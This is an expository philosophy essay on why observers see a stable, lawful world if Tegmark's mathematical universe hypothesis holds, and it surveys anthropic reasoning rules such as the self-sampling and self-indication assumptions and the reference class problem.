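# Why observers find themselves in one stable world if every mathematical structure exists

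## The hypothesis and the two facts it must explain

The mathematical universe hypothesis is the thesis that physical reality is itself a mathematical structure, not merely something mathematics describes. In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998), the cosmologist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematical structure is physically real and that our universe is one of infinitely many. The two claims are separable, but people who use the name usually mean both.

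The proposal offers an answer to the question of why the world has these laws and no others. If worlds with all the other laws exist too, nothing singled ours out. But someone who accepts that all structures exist, including those whose laws fail tomorrow, needs a further reason to expect our laws to keep holding. An ordinary physical theory specifies one set of laws, so anyone who accepts the theory already expects those laws to hold tomorrow.

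### What a mathematical structure is

A mathematical structure is a set of abstract objects that have no properties beyond their relations to one another. *The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) gives a small example, the group with two elements, 0 and 1. Its one operation obeys four rules: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. If we write "even" for 0 and "odd" for 1, the rules become familiar facts about sums: two even numbers make an even number, an even and an odd make an odd, and two odds make an even. The structure is still the same, because the relabelling turns every rule of one version into a rule of the other. Mathematicians call such a matching an isomorphism. A structure is what stays the same however its objects and relations are labelled, much as the number four is the same whether one writes "4" or "IV".

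A world of point particles that obey Newton's laws is a physical example. Each particle has a position at each time, so its history is a curve in a four-dimensional space, with three dimensions for place and one for time. The structure consists of these curves and the geometrical relations that Newton's laws impose on them. Nothing in it moves, since time is one of its dimensions. General relativity describes a richer structure, a curved space-time with fields on it. Tegmark thinks this would be a good candidate for our own structure if quantum physics did not rule it out. Nobody has yet found the structure that fully matches our world.

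### The argument for the hypothesis

Tegmark's 1998 paper begins by distinguishing three possibilities if the physical world exactly matches some mathematical structure: all mathematical structures exist physically, some do, or none do. Our own existence rules out "none". Most physicists who think the world is mathematical would say "some", but this leaves open why there should be a world in which the proton is about 1836 times as heavy as the electron and none in which it is 1996 times as heavy. Tegmark chose "all", writing that "physical existence is equivalent to mathematical existence."

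Tegmark follows the mathematician David Hilbert in taking mathematical existence to mean freedom from contradiction. He defines a structure as physically existing if the "self-aware substructures" in it, meaning parts that can think and are aware of themselves, as human beings are, perceive themselves as living in a physically real world. Much of the hypothesis depends on this second definition, because a sceptic can grant that a structure is free of contradiction and still deny that anything in it perceives anything, unless something more makes the structure real.

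In the 2007 paper, Tegmark argues for the first claim, that the world is a structure. He starts from a premise many scientists would accept, that there is an external reality completely independent of humans. If so, a complete description of that reality must make sense to beings who share none of our concepts, such as aliens or future supercomputers. It must therefore omit the meaning that words like "particle" and "observation" get from human experience, which Tegmark calls "baggage". This leaves objects with arbitrary labels and the relations between them, which is the definition of a mathematical structure. Isomorphic structures are the same structure, so if the world is isomorphic to a structure, it is that structure.

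Solipsists dispute the premise, and so may physicists who hold, with some versions of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, that there is no reality without observation. More people dispute the last step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, has no objection to the claim that the physical world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure with simple laws, but he disagrees with Tegmark's conclusion that the world *is* the structure. Perhaps the world consists of some stuff that the structure describes perfectly but that also has other properties. Tegmark replies that such properties would have no observable effects. That makes them useless to physics, but it does not show that they are absent, and anyone who thinks that being real is more than being consistently describable will say that these properties distinguish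 the world from the structure.

The step from "our world is a structure" to "all structures are worlds" rests on symmetry. If our world is only a structure, nothing else could make some structures real and others not. Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, lists this "mathematical democracy" as a separate assumption, but in 2007 he treats it as a consequence of the first claim. The 2007 paper also explores a narrower version, in which only structures whose relations a computer could work out in a finite number of steps exist. Tegmark concedes that virtually every successful theory in physics breaks this limit because they use continuous quantities.

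Many physicists and philosophers reject the hypothesis. What an observer should expect if it is true is a separate question, with its own literature.

### Four levels of multiverse, and a philosophical relative

Tegmark sorts theories of parallel universes into four levels:

- Level I consists of regions of our own space too distant for their light to have reached us. The laws there are the same and the starting conditions differ. If space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, an exact copy of the reader lives roughly 10 to the power of 10^29 metres away.
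- Level II consists of other "bubbles" left behind by cosmic inflation, a rapid stretching of the early universe. Physical constants, particles and even the number of dimensions may vary from bubble to bubble.
- Level III consists of the branches of the quantum wave function, on the "many worlds" reading of quantum mechanics.
- Level IV consists of all the other mathematical structures, with different fundamental equations.

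Levels I to III fit inside a single structure, and a person can believe in any of them without accepting the mathematical universe hypothesis. They already contain many copies of each observer. Level IV adds variation in the fundamental laws.

The closest philosophical view to Level IV is the modal realism that David Lewis (1986) defends in *On the Plurality of Worlds*. Modal realism is the view that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. Bricker (2014) explains in *David Lewis* that these worlds are as real and concrete as ours, and that no spatial, temporal or causal relations connect them. Lewis argued for them because they are useful to philosophers, who can use them to analyse necessity and possibility without taking either as primitive. Tegmark reached his view through physics and describes it as Lewis's theory in mathematical terms.

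Lewis's treatment of the word "actual" also applies to Tegmark's multiverse. Bricker reports that if being actual were a special property that only our world had, nobody could know that they had it, because inhabitants of other worlds would have the same evidence for thinking themselves actual. Lewis therefore took "actual" to work like "here", so that each speaker correctly uses it for their own world.

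### The view from outside and the view from inside

A mathematician studying a structure sees all of it at once, while an observer inside it sees only a small part, from a particular place. Tegmark calls these the bird perspective and the frog perspective. In the Newtonian example, the mathematician sees a tangle of curves, which Tegmark compares to spaghetti. Two bodies orbiting each other appear as two strands wound into a double helix, and the observer is a thick bundle of strands, knotted in a way that corresponds to particles storing and processing information. In general relativity, the structure contains all of history, and the observer is a tube running through space-time. Perceptions occur all along the tube, and the observer experiences their sequence as the passage of time.

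The gap between the outside and inside views widens in quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds reading, a wave function viewed from outside evolves deterministically, while observers inside it see random events with probabilities that physicists can calculate. In principle, a sufficiently able mathematician could derive every inside view from the outside view. Nobody knows how to do this in practice, and in 1998 Tegmark admitted that physicists had yet to find even one structure that they felt confident might contain observers.

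Three things determine what an observer perceives at a given instant: which structure the observer belongs to, which observer in that structure it is, and which moment of its life it is. Tegmark calls this combination a location. The brief stretch of experience at one location is an observer-moment. Self-location is the question of which location is one's own, and someone can know everything about what exists and still not know the answer. A mathematical structure is like a perfect city map with no "you are here" mark. Philosophers have proposed general rules for reasoning in this position, including the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions.

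Prediction then becomes a matter of counting locations. Suppose an observer has perceived Y up to now and wonders whether it will perceive X after a further interval Δt. Where observers do not split, the 1998 paper's rule is:

P(X | Y) ∝ Σ P(X | i, j, t + Δt) · P(Y | i, j, t)

Here i stands for the structure, j for the observer and t for the moment, and the sum runs over all three. Together they determine what the observer perceives, so each probability on the right is 0 or 1. The sum counts the cases in which an observer perceives Y and then X, and the probability of X is their share of all the cases in which an observer perceives Y. In an ordinary physical theory the sum covers one structure or a chosen few, but Tegmark includes every mathematical structure.

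### Stability: why the teacup stays a teacup

The world is lawful and stays that way. Bread nourished people yesterday and still does today, and the same few equations fit every experiment physicists have done within the equations' range. This is the fact of stability, and it is hard to understand if everything mathematical exists.

One mathematical structure matches our world up to noon and then continues by the laws we know, so a teacup on a table is still there a second later. Another matches our world just as exactly up to noon, but in it the cup then turns into a pheasant. We can construct the second structure by taking a space-time with fields on it, keeping every field value up to noon, and replacing the later values with ones that describe a pheasant. The result is a set of points with values attached, and it contains no contradiction. The new values could equally describe something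 else, and the change could come at any later time. For each lawful continuation there seem to be endlessly many lawless ones, which agree with everything observed so far and then stop following the known laws. An observer who counts them all equally should expect the cup to turn into something else at once, but it remains a cup.

*The mathematical universe*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong that shares its title with Tegmark's paper and defends the same view, raises the same worry. It describes a universe identical to ours except that the reader's head explodes at the end of the post. The essay notes that larger irregularities seem likelier than small ones because they can occur in more ways. It reaches no settled answer but considers three possibilities. Most irregularities may fall in empty regions where nobody will ever notice them, probabilities may make no sense over an infinite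 collection of equally likely items, or the reasoning may be sound and everyday observation may refute the hypothesis.

Lewis's realism faces this problem more directly. According to Bricker, Lewis held a principle of recombination, which says roughly that anything can coexist with anything else, or fail to. If duplicates of any two things can coexist in some world, it is hard to see why a duplicate of our past could not precede a duplicate of any future. Lewis titled one section of his book "A Road to Scepticism?", and Pruss (2001), in *Possible Worlds*, counts inductive and probabilistic paradoxes among the faults of Lewis's account.

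Tegmark has two replies to critics who say that on his view anything goes. The first is that people can imagine many things that correspond to no mathematical structure. This is a fair answer to someone who infers that an omnipotent god must exist in some universe and can enter all the others, because "omnipotent" carries baggage that no set of bare relations captures. But it doesn't rule out the pheasant, which needs only field values. The second reply, restricting the hypothesis to computable structures, doesn't rule it out either, because if a program can specify the known laws, a slightly longer one can specify the same laws with an exception at noon.

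The other reply is that known physics already permits miracles, through thermal fluctuations or quantum tunnelling, but at odds so small that we never see them. On this reply, it is also far from obvious that other structures make miracles common while staying regular enough for observers to evolve. But the puzzle arises even if miracles are rare in every structure, as long as a great many structures each contain one exception to their regularities after observers have evolved.

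The counting argument has a weak point, because it compares infinite collections, and proportions among those depend on how one arranges them. There are infinitely many lawful continuations too, if only because the lawful structure can differ from ours in places we have not looked. Half of the whole numbers are even if one lists them in the usual order. If one lists two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but only a third are even. Proportions therefore require a measure, a rule that gives structures or observers their weights. The weights cannot all be equal, because over an endless list of structures any equal weight above zero adds up to infinity, and a weight of zero adds up to zero. Tegmark calls the problem of finding the right measure "horrendous" at Level IV.

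Without a measure, the bare hypothesis does not predict anything, including chaos, so stability still needs an explanation. A measure that favoured lawful structures would explain it. One candidate is based on algorithmic probability, which gives more weight to what a short computer program can produce. But it is hard to justify such a measure except by the stability it produces, and a measure chosen for that reason would assume what it was meant to explain.

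### Singularity: why each observer is one being, here and now

Each observer finds itself to be a single being, in one place, at one time. This fact of singularity needs explaining because nothing obvious corresponds to it in the view from outside, where the observer is a tube through spacetime, many years long, with no point marked as now. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, the tube also branches, so one person can end up in several different situations, and the person on each branch still feels unique. Tegmark says that we perceive ourselves as local and unique even if we are neither.

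In an infinite space, many people have the same memories as the reader, and Tegmark notes that all of them feel that they are "you". Their lives will eventually diverge, so someone who knew the state of the entire cosmos could still be unable to work out what they themselves would see next. Given a measure, they could calculate only what share of the copies would see each thing.

Lewis's treatment of "actual" may dissolve part of the puzzle. If a person asks why, of all the locations there are, this one is theirs, one can answer that every occupant of every location correctly calls it "this one". That seems right, but it doesn't explain what the person should expect or why experience comes in portions of this size. The rule for prediction given earlier sums over observers, j, which assumes that the observers have already been picked out and followed through time. A structure has no labels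 on its parts, so someone has to decide which sets of strands make up one observer, whether two exact copies count once or twice, and which later bundle continues an earlier one. Different decisions give different sums, and so different expectations about the teacup.

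## How reasoning from observer selection works

To work out what you should expect to see, you have to turn facts about observers in general into an expectation about yourself. The rules philosophers and physicists use for this grew out of the simpler point that nobody can observe a place where observers cannot exist.

### From a truism to a rule of probability

The physicist Brandon Carter made that point in 1974 and named it the anthropic principle. He later regretted the name because the point holds for any observer, not only humans. The weak anthropic principle applies it to our location in the universe, which must be special enough for observers to exist there. Although most of space is cold and nearly empty, we should not be surprised that we live on a temperate planet.

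In the language of probability, the principle amounts to conditioning on the existence of an observer. For any theory T,

P(T | an observer exists) ∝ P(T) · P(at least one observer exists | T)

A theory on which observers almost certainly never arise therefore loses credibility. Some critics object that a truism cannot explain anything. In *Anthropic Principles*, a chapter of the book *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) quotes John Leslie's reply that it is also a truism that three fours make twelve, but it helps to explain why you should stay out of a wood that three groups of four lions entered and only eleven left. A truism can help explain something when combined with relevant facts. Here those facts are that many different places exist, some with observers and some without, and the mathematical universe hypothesis posits the widest possible range of them.

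Bostrom thinks the principle is true but too weak. Black holes evaporate by emitting particles at random, so there is a tiny chance that one will emit a human brain in any given state, including a brain that seems to remember reading a thermometer. If the universe contains infinitely many black holes, every observation a human could make occurs somewhere. On one theory of such a universe, the radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, as astronomers have measured, and on another it is 3.1 degrees. Both theories make it certain that some observer gets a reading of 2.7, even if that observer is only a brain that a black hole has just emitted. The fact that someone gets this reading therefore doesn't change the odds between the theories, and by the same argument neither could any other measurement. At Tegmark's Level IV the same problem arises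 without black holes, because any observation that some structure can contain occurs in that structure.

Readings of 2.7 are common on the first theory and extremely rare on the second, but *someone* gets that reading on either theory. The rarity matters only if the evidence is that *I* get it, and only if I should expect to get a common reading rather than a rare one.

### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

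Bostrom builds that expectation into a rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers from which you count yourself a random draw, and for the moment it can include everyone. Let N(w) be the number of class members in world w, and let Nₑ(w) be the number of them who have the same evidence e as you. Then

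P(I have evidence e | w) = Nₑ(w) / N(w)

and Bayes' theorem gives

SSA: P(w | e) ∝ P(w) · Nₑ(w) / N(w)

A reading of 2.7 now supports the theory on which most observers get that reading, and astronomy can carry on.

The words "as if" matter because SSA is advice about how to spread one's confidence, and it doesn't require that anyone was actually selected at random. An earlier principle, from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, described each person's location as "picked at random" from those of all intelligent observers. Bostrom asks who did the picking, and imagines God throwing darts at a map of the multiverse and sending a soul to wherever each dart lands. Later critics attack SSA's status as advice.

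The self-indication assumption (SIA) tells you to treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before considering anything else you know, you multiply the prior probability of each world by N(w). If you then apply SSA, the N(w) you multiplied by cancels the N(w) you divide by:

SIA: P(w | e) ∝ P(w) · Nₑ(w)

Only observers with your evidence are left in the formula. Observers in other situations make no difference, however many there are.

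An example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose exactly one of two worlds exists, each with a prior probability of 1/2. World S has 10 observers, all in ordered surroundings. World L has 1,000 observers, 10 in ordered surroundings and 990 in chaotic ones. You see that your surroundings are ordered.

| Rule | Weight of S | Weight of L | Probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak anthropic principle | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 × 1 | 1/2 |
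| SSA, all observers in the class | 1/2 × 10/10 | 1/2 × 10/1,000 | about 0.99 |
| SIA | 1/2 × 10 | 1/2 × 10 | 1/2 |
| SSA, only order-seeing observers in the class | 1/2 × 10/10 | 1/2 × 10/10 | 1/2 |

The weak principle leaves the odds even because both worlds contain observers. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, you are certain to see order in S but have only a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing it in L, so seeing order favours S by a hundred to one. Under SIA, before you look at your surroundings, you think L is a hundred times likelier than S because it has a hundred times as many observers. Seeing order then favours S by the same factor, which makes the odds even again. Whether your orderly surroundings are evidence against a mostly chaotic world therefore depends on which rule you adopt.

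Each rule has an unwelcome consequence. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) gives a short version of the one for SIA, known as the Presumptuous Philosopher. Scientists have two equally well-supported theories, one with a trillion observers in the universe and the other with a trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA can tell them that the second is a trillion times more probable and that they need not do any experiments.

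The trouble with SSA shows up in the Incubator, a thought experiment that *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (Dorr and Arntzenius, 2016) works through. A machine in an otherwise empty world creates one observer in cell 1 of a dungeon and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates 99 more observers in cells 2 to 100. You know all this, step out of your cell and find that it is cell 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed tails but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed heads, so SSA puts the probability of heads at 1/101. These are the same odds as for world L above. Applied to the order in which human beings are born, this reasoning becomes the Doomsday argument, in which your early place in the sequence is evidence against a future with a vast number of people.

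Dorr and Arntzenius accept the answer of 1/101. A general bias towards large populations would avoid it, but would also make us confident, before we had found any life elsewhere, that life evolves easily and that the average galaxy is full of inhabited solar systems. They also argue that the bias can't be justified by saying that "I am an observer" is more probable the more observers there are. To produce the results that followers of SIA want, that probability would have to grow in proportion to the number of observers without limit, and no probability can exceed 1. Followers of SIA must instead build the bias into the priors for the worlds themselves, even when a fair coin decides between them.

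### Observer-moments

People learn things during their lives, so a rule that samples whole observers leaves out some of their information. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, Bostrom samples observer-moments instead. Under his strong self-sampling assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. In the simplest case, Mr Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2, and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. At every moment he should give probability 2/3 to being in Room 1. The length of a moment does not matter, provided all moments are equally long.

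Bostrom puts the rule into a general formula, the Observation Equation. In slightly simplified notation,

P(h | e) = (1/γ) · Σ P(w_σ) / N(w_σ)

The sum runs over every possible observer-moment σ that has evidence e and of which hypothesis h is true. The world that contains σ is w_σ, and N(w_σ) is the number of observer-moments in that world that belong to your reference class. The constant γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If each observer in the example has one moment, each of the 10 order-seeing moments in S contributes 1/2 divided by 10, for a total of 0.5. Each of the 10 in L contributes 1/2 divided by 1,000, for a total of 0.005. That again gives S a probability of about 0.99. Leaving out the division by N gives SIA's answer.

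Dorr and Arntzenius propose a closely related rule for cases where total observer-time is finite. Your prior probability of having some property F, given a hypothesis H, should equal the share of all observer-time that you expect observers with F to take up if H is true. Their rule does not mention a reference class, but it depends on what "observer" means.

### The reference class problem

The second and fourth rows of the table apply the same rule to the same facts. They differ only in who belongs to the reference class, and this changes the probability of S from 0.99 to 1/2. SSA is therefore incomplete without a specified reference class, and philosophers have not agreed on which one to use.

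Bostrom argues for narrower classes in some cases. In another version of the Incubator, heads creates a black-bearded observer and a white-bearded one, while tails creates only the black-bearded one. Each observer spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. Suppose the lights are on and you see that your beard is black. If all observer-moments belong to one class, counting one per observer per hour, moments like yours make up half the class on tails and a quarter on heads, so you should give heads a probability of 1/3. If your class contains only moments in which the observer knows their beard is black, you should give heads a probability of 1/2.

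The standard argument for 1/3 is that you would have given that answer in the dark on the supposition that your beard was black, so you should keep it when you learn that your beard is black. Bostrom replies that you have also lost information, since you can no longer truly think "this is a moment in the dark", and that moments in such different positions need not belong to the same reference class. He does not claim that using a universal reference class is irrational, and someone willing to accept the Doomsday argument and similar arguments can keep using one.

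The class can also be too narrow. The narrowest choice contains only the observer-moments that you cannot tell apart from your own. With that class, the reading of 2.7 degrees is again useless as evidence, because every member has the same reading on either theory, and the calculation ignores how rare such members are among other observers. Bostrom therefore rejects this choice and requires the class to include some observers whose evidence differs from yours. This counts against the last row of the table as a general policy, because if you compare yourself only with observers who see order, seeing order can never count against a world that contains even one of them.

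The class of observers can also be too broad or too narrow. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that if rocks counted as observers, the fact that you are not a rock would be strong evidence that rocks are scarce. If only five-toed bipeds counted, you would remain confident that you are one, whatever you saw.

Intuitions are less steady between these extremes. The physicist Sean Carroll imagines two theories that differ only over whether 10 trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet of the star Tau Ceti, and thinks it absurd to rule out the lizards on the grounds that we are not lizards. Dorr and Arntzenius answer with a series of cases. Suppose that on one theory nearly all human-like creatures have DNA with more than two base pairs, and on another they have two, as we do. Discovering our two base pairs would surely support the second theory. Our having five toes on each foot should likewise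 count against a theory on which nearly everyone has six. We have always known how many toes we have, but the order in which we learn things should not matter. It is then hard to explain why lizards are different, unless their minds are so alien that they hardly count as observers.

Dorr and Arntzenius do not think there is a sharp line between observers and everything else. They would allow degrees of observerhood and accept that reasonable people may differ over them. They also say that the choice of definition has not affected any comparison that has come up in physics. If a theory predicts a huge number of Boltzmann brains (short-lived brain-like things that form by random fluctuation), they outnumber ordinary observers on any sensible definition. If a theory's observers mostly see chaos, our evidence counts against the theory whether or not we count bodiless brains as observers.

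A recent paper makes a stronger claim, that the choice of class does not matter at all as long as the class is large enough. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, ask how probable it is, on a given theory, both that a reasoner called Alice exists with all her particular memories and that she is the one "selected" from among the observers:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) · P(Alice is selected | Alice exists)

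They call the method Full Indexical Conditioning. In the example, each observer who sees order has some tiny chance ε of being Alice in every detail. She exists with probability 10ε in both worlds and is selected with probability 1/10 in S and 1/1,000 in L, so the probability of S is 0.99. An earlier proposal by Radford Neal omits the selection term and conditions only on the existence of someone with Alice's memories. It gives S a probability of 1/2, as SIA does in this example.

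Dividing the probability in this way shows where the competing answers come from. It also gives the weak anthropic principle as a special case. If the question is only how easily life arises, then in a universe with M observers, Alice exists with probability Mε and is selected with probability 1/M. The factor of M cancels when these are multiplied, leaving the probability that there is at least one observer.

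To show that the choice of reference class does not matter, Brewer and colleagues suppose that Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If her class is everyone in Wales and the USA, her birthplace is evidence that Wales has a high share of that total population. If her class is everyone in the UK and North America, the formula becomes the product of the UK's share of the total and Wales's share of the UK. Her evidence bears on both shares, and what she learns about Wales's share of the UK is the same as before. However, a class too small for the question does cause errors. If Alice compares herself only with herself, the selection term disappears and the Presumptuous Philosopher problem returns.

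This works when the extra share is independent of what one wants to know, and the paper's appendix includes a correction for cases where it is not. The share is not independent in worlds S and L if each hypothesis fixes the whole contents of its world. Suppose S also contains 990 rocks and L contains none. If the class includes rocks, it is large enough in the paper's sense, but observers who see order are then 10 out of 1,000 in both worlds, and the probability of S falls from 0.99 to 1/2. The result is useful for estimating proportions within one population, but it does not settle who belongs in the class when the rival hypotheses are about everything that exists.

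### What changes if everything exists

So far only one of the two worlds has been real, but on the mathematical universe hypothesis both are, and this changes the calculation. *How to Select Observers* (Garisto 2020) explains why with a prison that has one block of two cells and one block of six. Suppose you are a prisoner there and learn that your cell is number 2 in its block. Each block has a cell 2, and you could equally well be in either, so the probability that you are in the small block is 1/2. Suppose instead that a warden picks a block at random, then picks a prisoner at random from that block, and finds that the prisoner is in cell 2. The chance of picking that cell was 1/2 if the block was the small one and 1/6 if it was the large one, so the probability of the small block is 3/4. The answers differ because only the warden's procedure selects a block before selecting a prisoner.

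Garisto calls a reality in which everything deemed possible exists the inclusiverse, and argues that self-location there is like the prisoner's problem. If only one of several hypotheses is true, self-location is more like the warden's problem. Burock makes the same distinction with wolves. If a forest contains either a pack of 5 or a pack of 10, and someone is bound to show you a wolf either way, you learn nothing from seeing it about which pack is there. But if both packs are there and you see one wolf at random, the odds are two to one that it comes from the larger pack.

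If S and L both exist, there are 1,010 observers, and before looking around you should think it about 99 per cent likely that you are in L. When you see order, you know that you are one of 20 observers, 10 in each world, so the probability that you are in S is 1/2. This calculation uses SSA with every observer in the reference class, and the result now agrees with SIA. Restricting the class to observers who see order also gives 10 out of 20. The reference class no longer affects the answer, as long as it includes everyone who has your evidence.

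The Observation Equation shows why this holds in general. If there is only one hypothesis about what exists, P(w_σ) and N(w_σ) are the same for every term in the sum, and they cancel. The probability of h is then the number of observer-moments that have your evidence and of which h is true, divided by the number that have your evidence. This is Tegmark's rule for prediction, which also counts cases. Bostrom adds that one can give each observer-moment a weight μ(σ), for instance because quantum mechanics assigns different weights to different branches, or because some moments are clearer or more intense than others. With weights, the rule becomes

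P(h | e) = Σ μ(σ) over moments with e and h / Σ μ(σ) over moments with e

Tomasik observes in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that if you treat all observers like yourself as equally likely to be you, you can work out where you are in a given multiverse, but not which multiverse exists. (A later update to the essay calls much of its reasoning confused.) The old difficulty of working out which multiverse exists disappears for someone who is already sure that every structure exists, because they only need to work out where they are.

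But the answer now depends entirely on μ. If each order-seeing moment in S has a hundred times the weight of each one in L, the probability of being in S is again about 0.99. If each one in L has a hundred times the weight of each one in S, the probability is about 0.01. Neither SSA nor SIA determines which weights to use. Equal weights seem natural with 1,010 observers, but with infinitely many there is no simple count for equal weights to match.

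SSA and SIA agree only once one accepts that everything exists, and they disagree about whether to accept it. The disagreement shows up when we compare the hypothesis that S and L both exist with the hypothesis that only one does, with S and L equally likely to be the one. Under SSA, the probability of seeing order is 20/1,010, or about 0.02, if both exist, and about 0.5 if only one does, so your orderly surroundings favour the smaller reality by about 25 to 1. Under SIA, they favour the larger reality by 2 to 1, because it has 20 observers in your position and the smaller has 10.

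Garisto makes the SSA comparison in general form and warns that it depends on a further assumption. If only one world exists but L is a hundred times more likely than S to be that world, order is equally improbable on either hypothesis, so it does not support one over the other. Believers in the mathematical universe who use SSA must find weights on which observers in ordered surroundings are not rare, or their own experience will count heavily against their theory. If they use SIA instead, they gain support from the mere number of observers, as the presumptuous philosopher does.

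### Whether any of these rules is binding

Dorr and Arntzenius argue that science cannot do without some rule of this kind. In their example, you and 20 friends are randomly assigned to the 21 rooms of a hotel, one to each room. You remember that either 20 of the rooms are red or only one is, and you find yourself in a red room. "Someone is in a red room" would be true in either case, but "I am in a red room" is 20 times as probable if 20 rooms are red, and it seems obvious that you should reason from the second statement.

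Some philosophers hold that facts about one's own location should never affect one's beliefs about what the world contains. They can reach the same conclusion about the hotel by taking the evidence to be that someone is in a red room with exactly this light, these sounds and these memories. That description is about twenty times as likely to fit someone if twenty red rooms are occupied as it is if only one is.

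A person who refuses to use "I got this result" as evidence can never learn from an experiment which large-universe theory is true. Dorr and Arntzenius describe two theories that give different values for a physical constant. An experiment that measures it yields 34.31 in about 1 trial in 20 on the first theory and about 1 in 1,000 on the second. If you run the experiment and get 34.31, the odds of the first theory against the second should rise by a factor of 50 (the paper gives 20, apparently a slip). But if the population is vast, then on both theories someone with exactly your experiences gets that result, however fully you describe those experiences, so learning that someone got it doesn't favour either theory.

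This shows that scientists need such a rule, but not that rationality requires one. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that it does not, and first distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only superficially about your location in time. In every possible version of the world, you woke at one particular time, which a biological process determined, so facts about how long people sleep can guide your estimate.

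Now suppose that someone makes two copies of you, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy may know every physical fact about the one world that contains them both and still not know which copy it is. This is pure self-locating uncertainty. No process puts "you" into one body and not the other, so there is no such process for your probabilities to describe. Adlam concludes that the only constraint on them is consistency.

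The natural objection is that the copies are exactly alike and should therefore get equal probabilities. Adlam answers with a problem about ordinary chance. Someone drops a needle onto floorboards, and we ask how likely it is to land across a crack. Treating all angles of the needle as equally likely gives one answer, while treating all distances between its two ends, measured across the boards, as equally likely gives another. Indifference alone does not determine which quantity to treat this way. The right answer depends on how the person drops the needle, which one can investigate by experiment.

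In the pure case, there is no process to investigate that drops a person into one copy rather than another. Suppose that five copies of a person have masses in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. One could give each copy a probability of 1/5, or assign probability in proportion to mass and give the heaviest 10/18. People find equal probabilities more natural, but Adlam thinks they have carried that intuition over from cases where such a process exists. Adlam also argues that success in betting cannot decide the question, because what counts as success depends on whose winnings one cares about.

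Adlam treats an entire multiverse as a single possible world, so the question of which universe within it is yours is purely self-locating. Your evidence still rules out your being an observer who sees something different. But if every structure exists, some of the observers whose experience matches yours exactly are about to watch a teacup turn into a pheasant, and on Adlam's view you would not be making a mistake if you expected to be one of them. The mathematical universe hypothesis would then make no predictions, whatever measure one attached to it.

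This freedom may not be complete. Adlam discusses a case in which you know that one of 1,000 observers exactly like you is a simulation. If none of them were simulations, you could be certain that you were not one, so it seems that with only one simulation you should be nearly certain. Adlam replies that the certainty when there are no simulations rests on an ordinary fact, that no simulation has experiences like yours. When there is one, this is false, not almost true. The reply is consistent, but it allows someone to be confident that they are the one simulation in 1,000, which few people will accept.

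Dorr and Arntzenius can also give a more general defence. They already hold that some priors are more reasonable than others, chiefly those that favour simpler theories, even though no physical process selected the laws of nature with a preference for simple ones. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to favour simple laws therefore needs a reason other than the lack of a physical process to reject a constraint on priors about self-location.

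Brewer and colleagues offer a weaker defence. They say that talk of sampling does not require a random mechanism, just as you can give each of three doors a probability of 1/3 of hiding a prize without believing that anyone placed it at random. But someone did place the prize, and each door corresponds to a different way the world might be. Under Adlam's classification this is ordinary uncertainty, so the comparison does not apply to the disputed cases.

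Burock agrees that the main problem is the lack of a selection process but denies that it has anything to do with observers. In a story by Leslie, an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. You have an emerald and do not know which century you are in. SSA gives a probability of 5,000/5,003 that you are in the later century. Burock replaces the people with two groups of green balls, three in one and 5,000 in the other, and supposes that you are holding a ball without knowing which group it came from. The intuition and the arithmetic are the same. SSA is then one instance of a general habit of treating things as random samples when nobody has said how they were chosen, and the habit is no more reliable for people than for balls.

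Burock also thinks that a set of indistinguishable experiences should count as one outcome, however many members it has. That goes too far where a selection process exists, since a random draw from an urn with 999 identical white balls and one black ball will nearly always yield white. Without such a process, it is much less clear that the number of members must matter, and getting from a count to a probability requires a further step.

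Burock's main argument is a dilemma. If observers have a first-person point of view that no physical description captures, then "I observe X" does not appear in any physical theory, so no such theory can give it a probability. The alternative is that observers are physical systems like any others. For example, a robot that reads "You are here" on a library map can update a variable for its own position and find the exit, and a physical description of the robot leaves out nothing about its point of view. But then one could just as well test theories by the number of ants they predict, and Burock adds that ants are better defined than observers.

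Scientists can live with the second option when they compare ordinary theories, since evidence about ants still counts. That option is more awkward for someone who believes that everything exists. Tegmark has already chosen it, because he takes observers to be parts of a mathematical structure. He cannot use evidence to rule out rival populations, because all of them are real. What he should expect depends on which patterns he counts as observers and how much weight he gives each.

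## Why selection alone does not give a stable world

Observer selection explains some of the order around us, whatever weights one gives to structures and observers, because a structure of pure noise contains no observers. But it explains only the order that observers have needed so far.

### The order that observers need

In his 1998 paper, Tegmark asks what a structure must be like to contain a part that is aware of itself. He does not insist on a metabolism, atoms or even an experience of space. He does insist on some capacity for logical thought, and since one thought has to follow another, the thinker must experience some form of time. This leads him to three conditions:

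- Complexity: the structure must be rich enough to contain a thinker. The basic systems of textbook algebra presumably are not.
- Predictability: the thinker must be able to infer something about what it will perceive next. Tegmark's example is that an empty desk will probably stay empty for the next second and not turn into an elephant.
- Stability: the thinker must last long enough to make such inferences.

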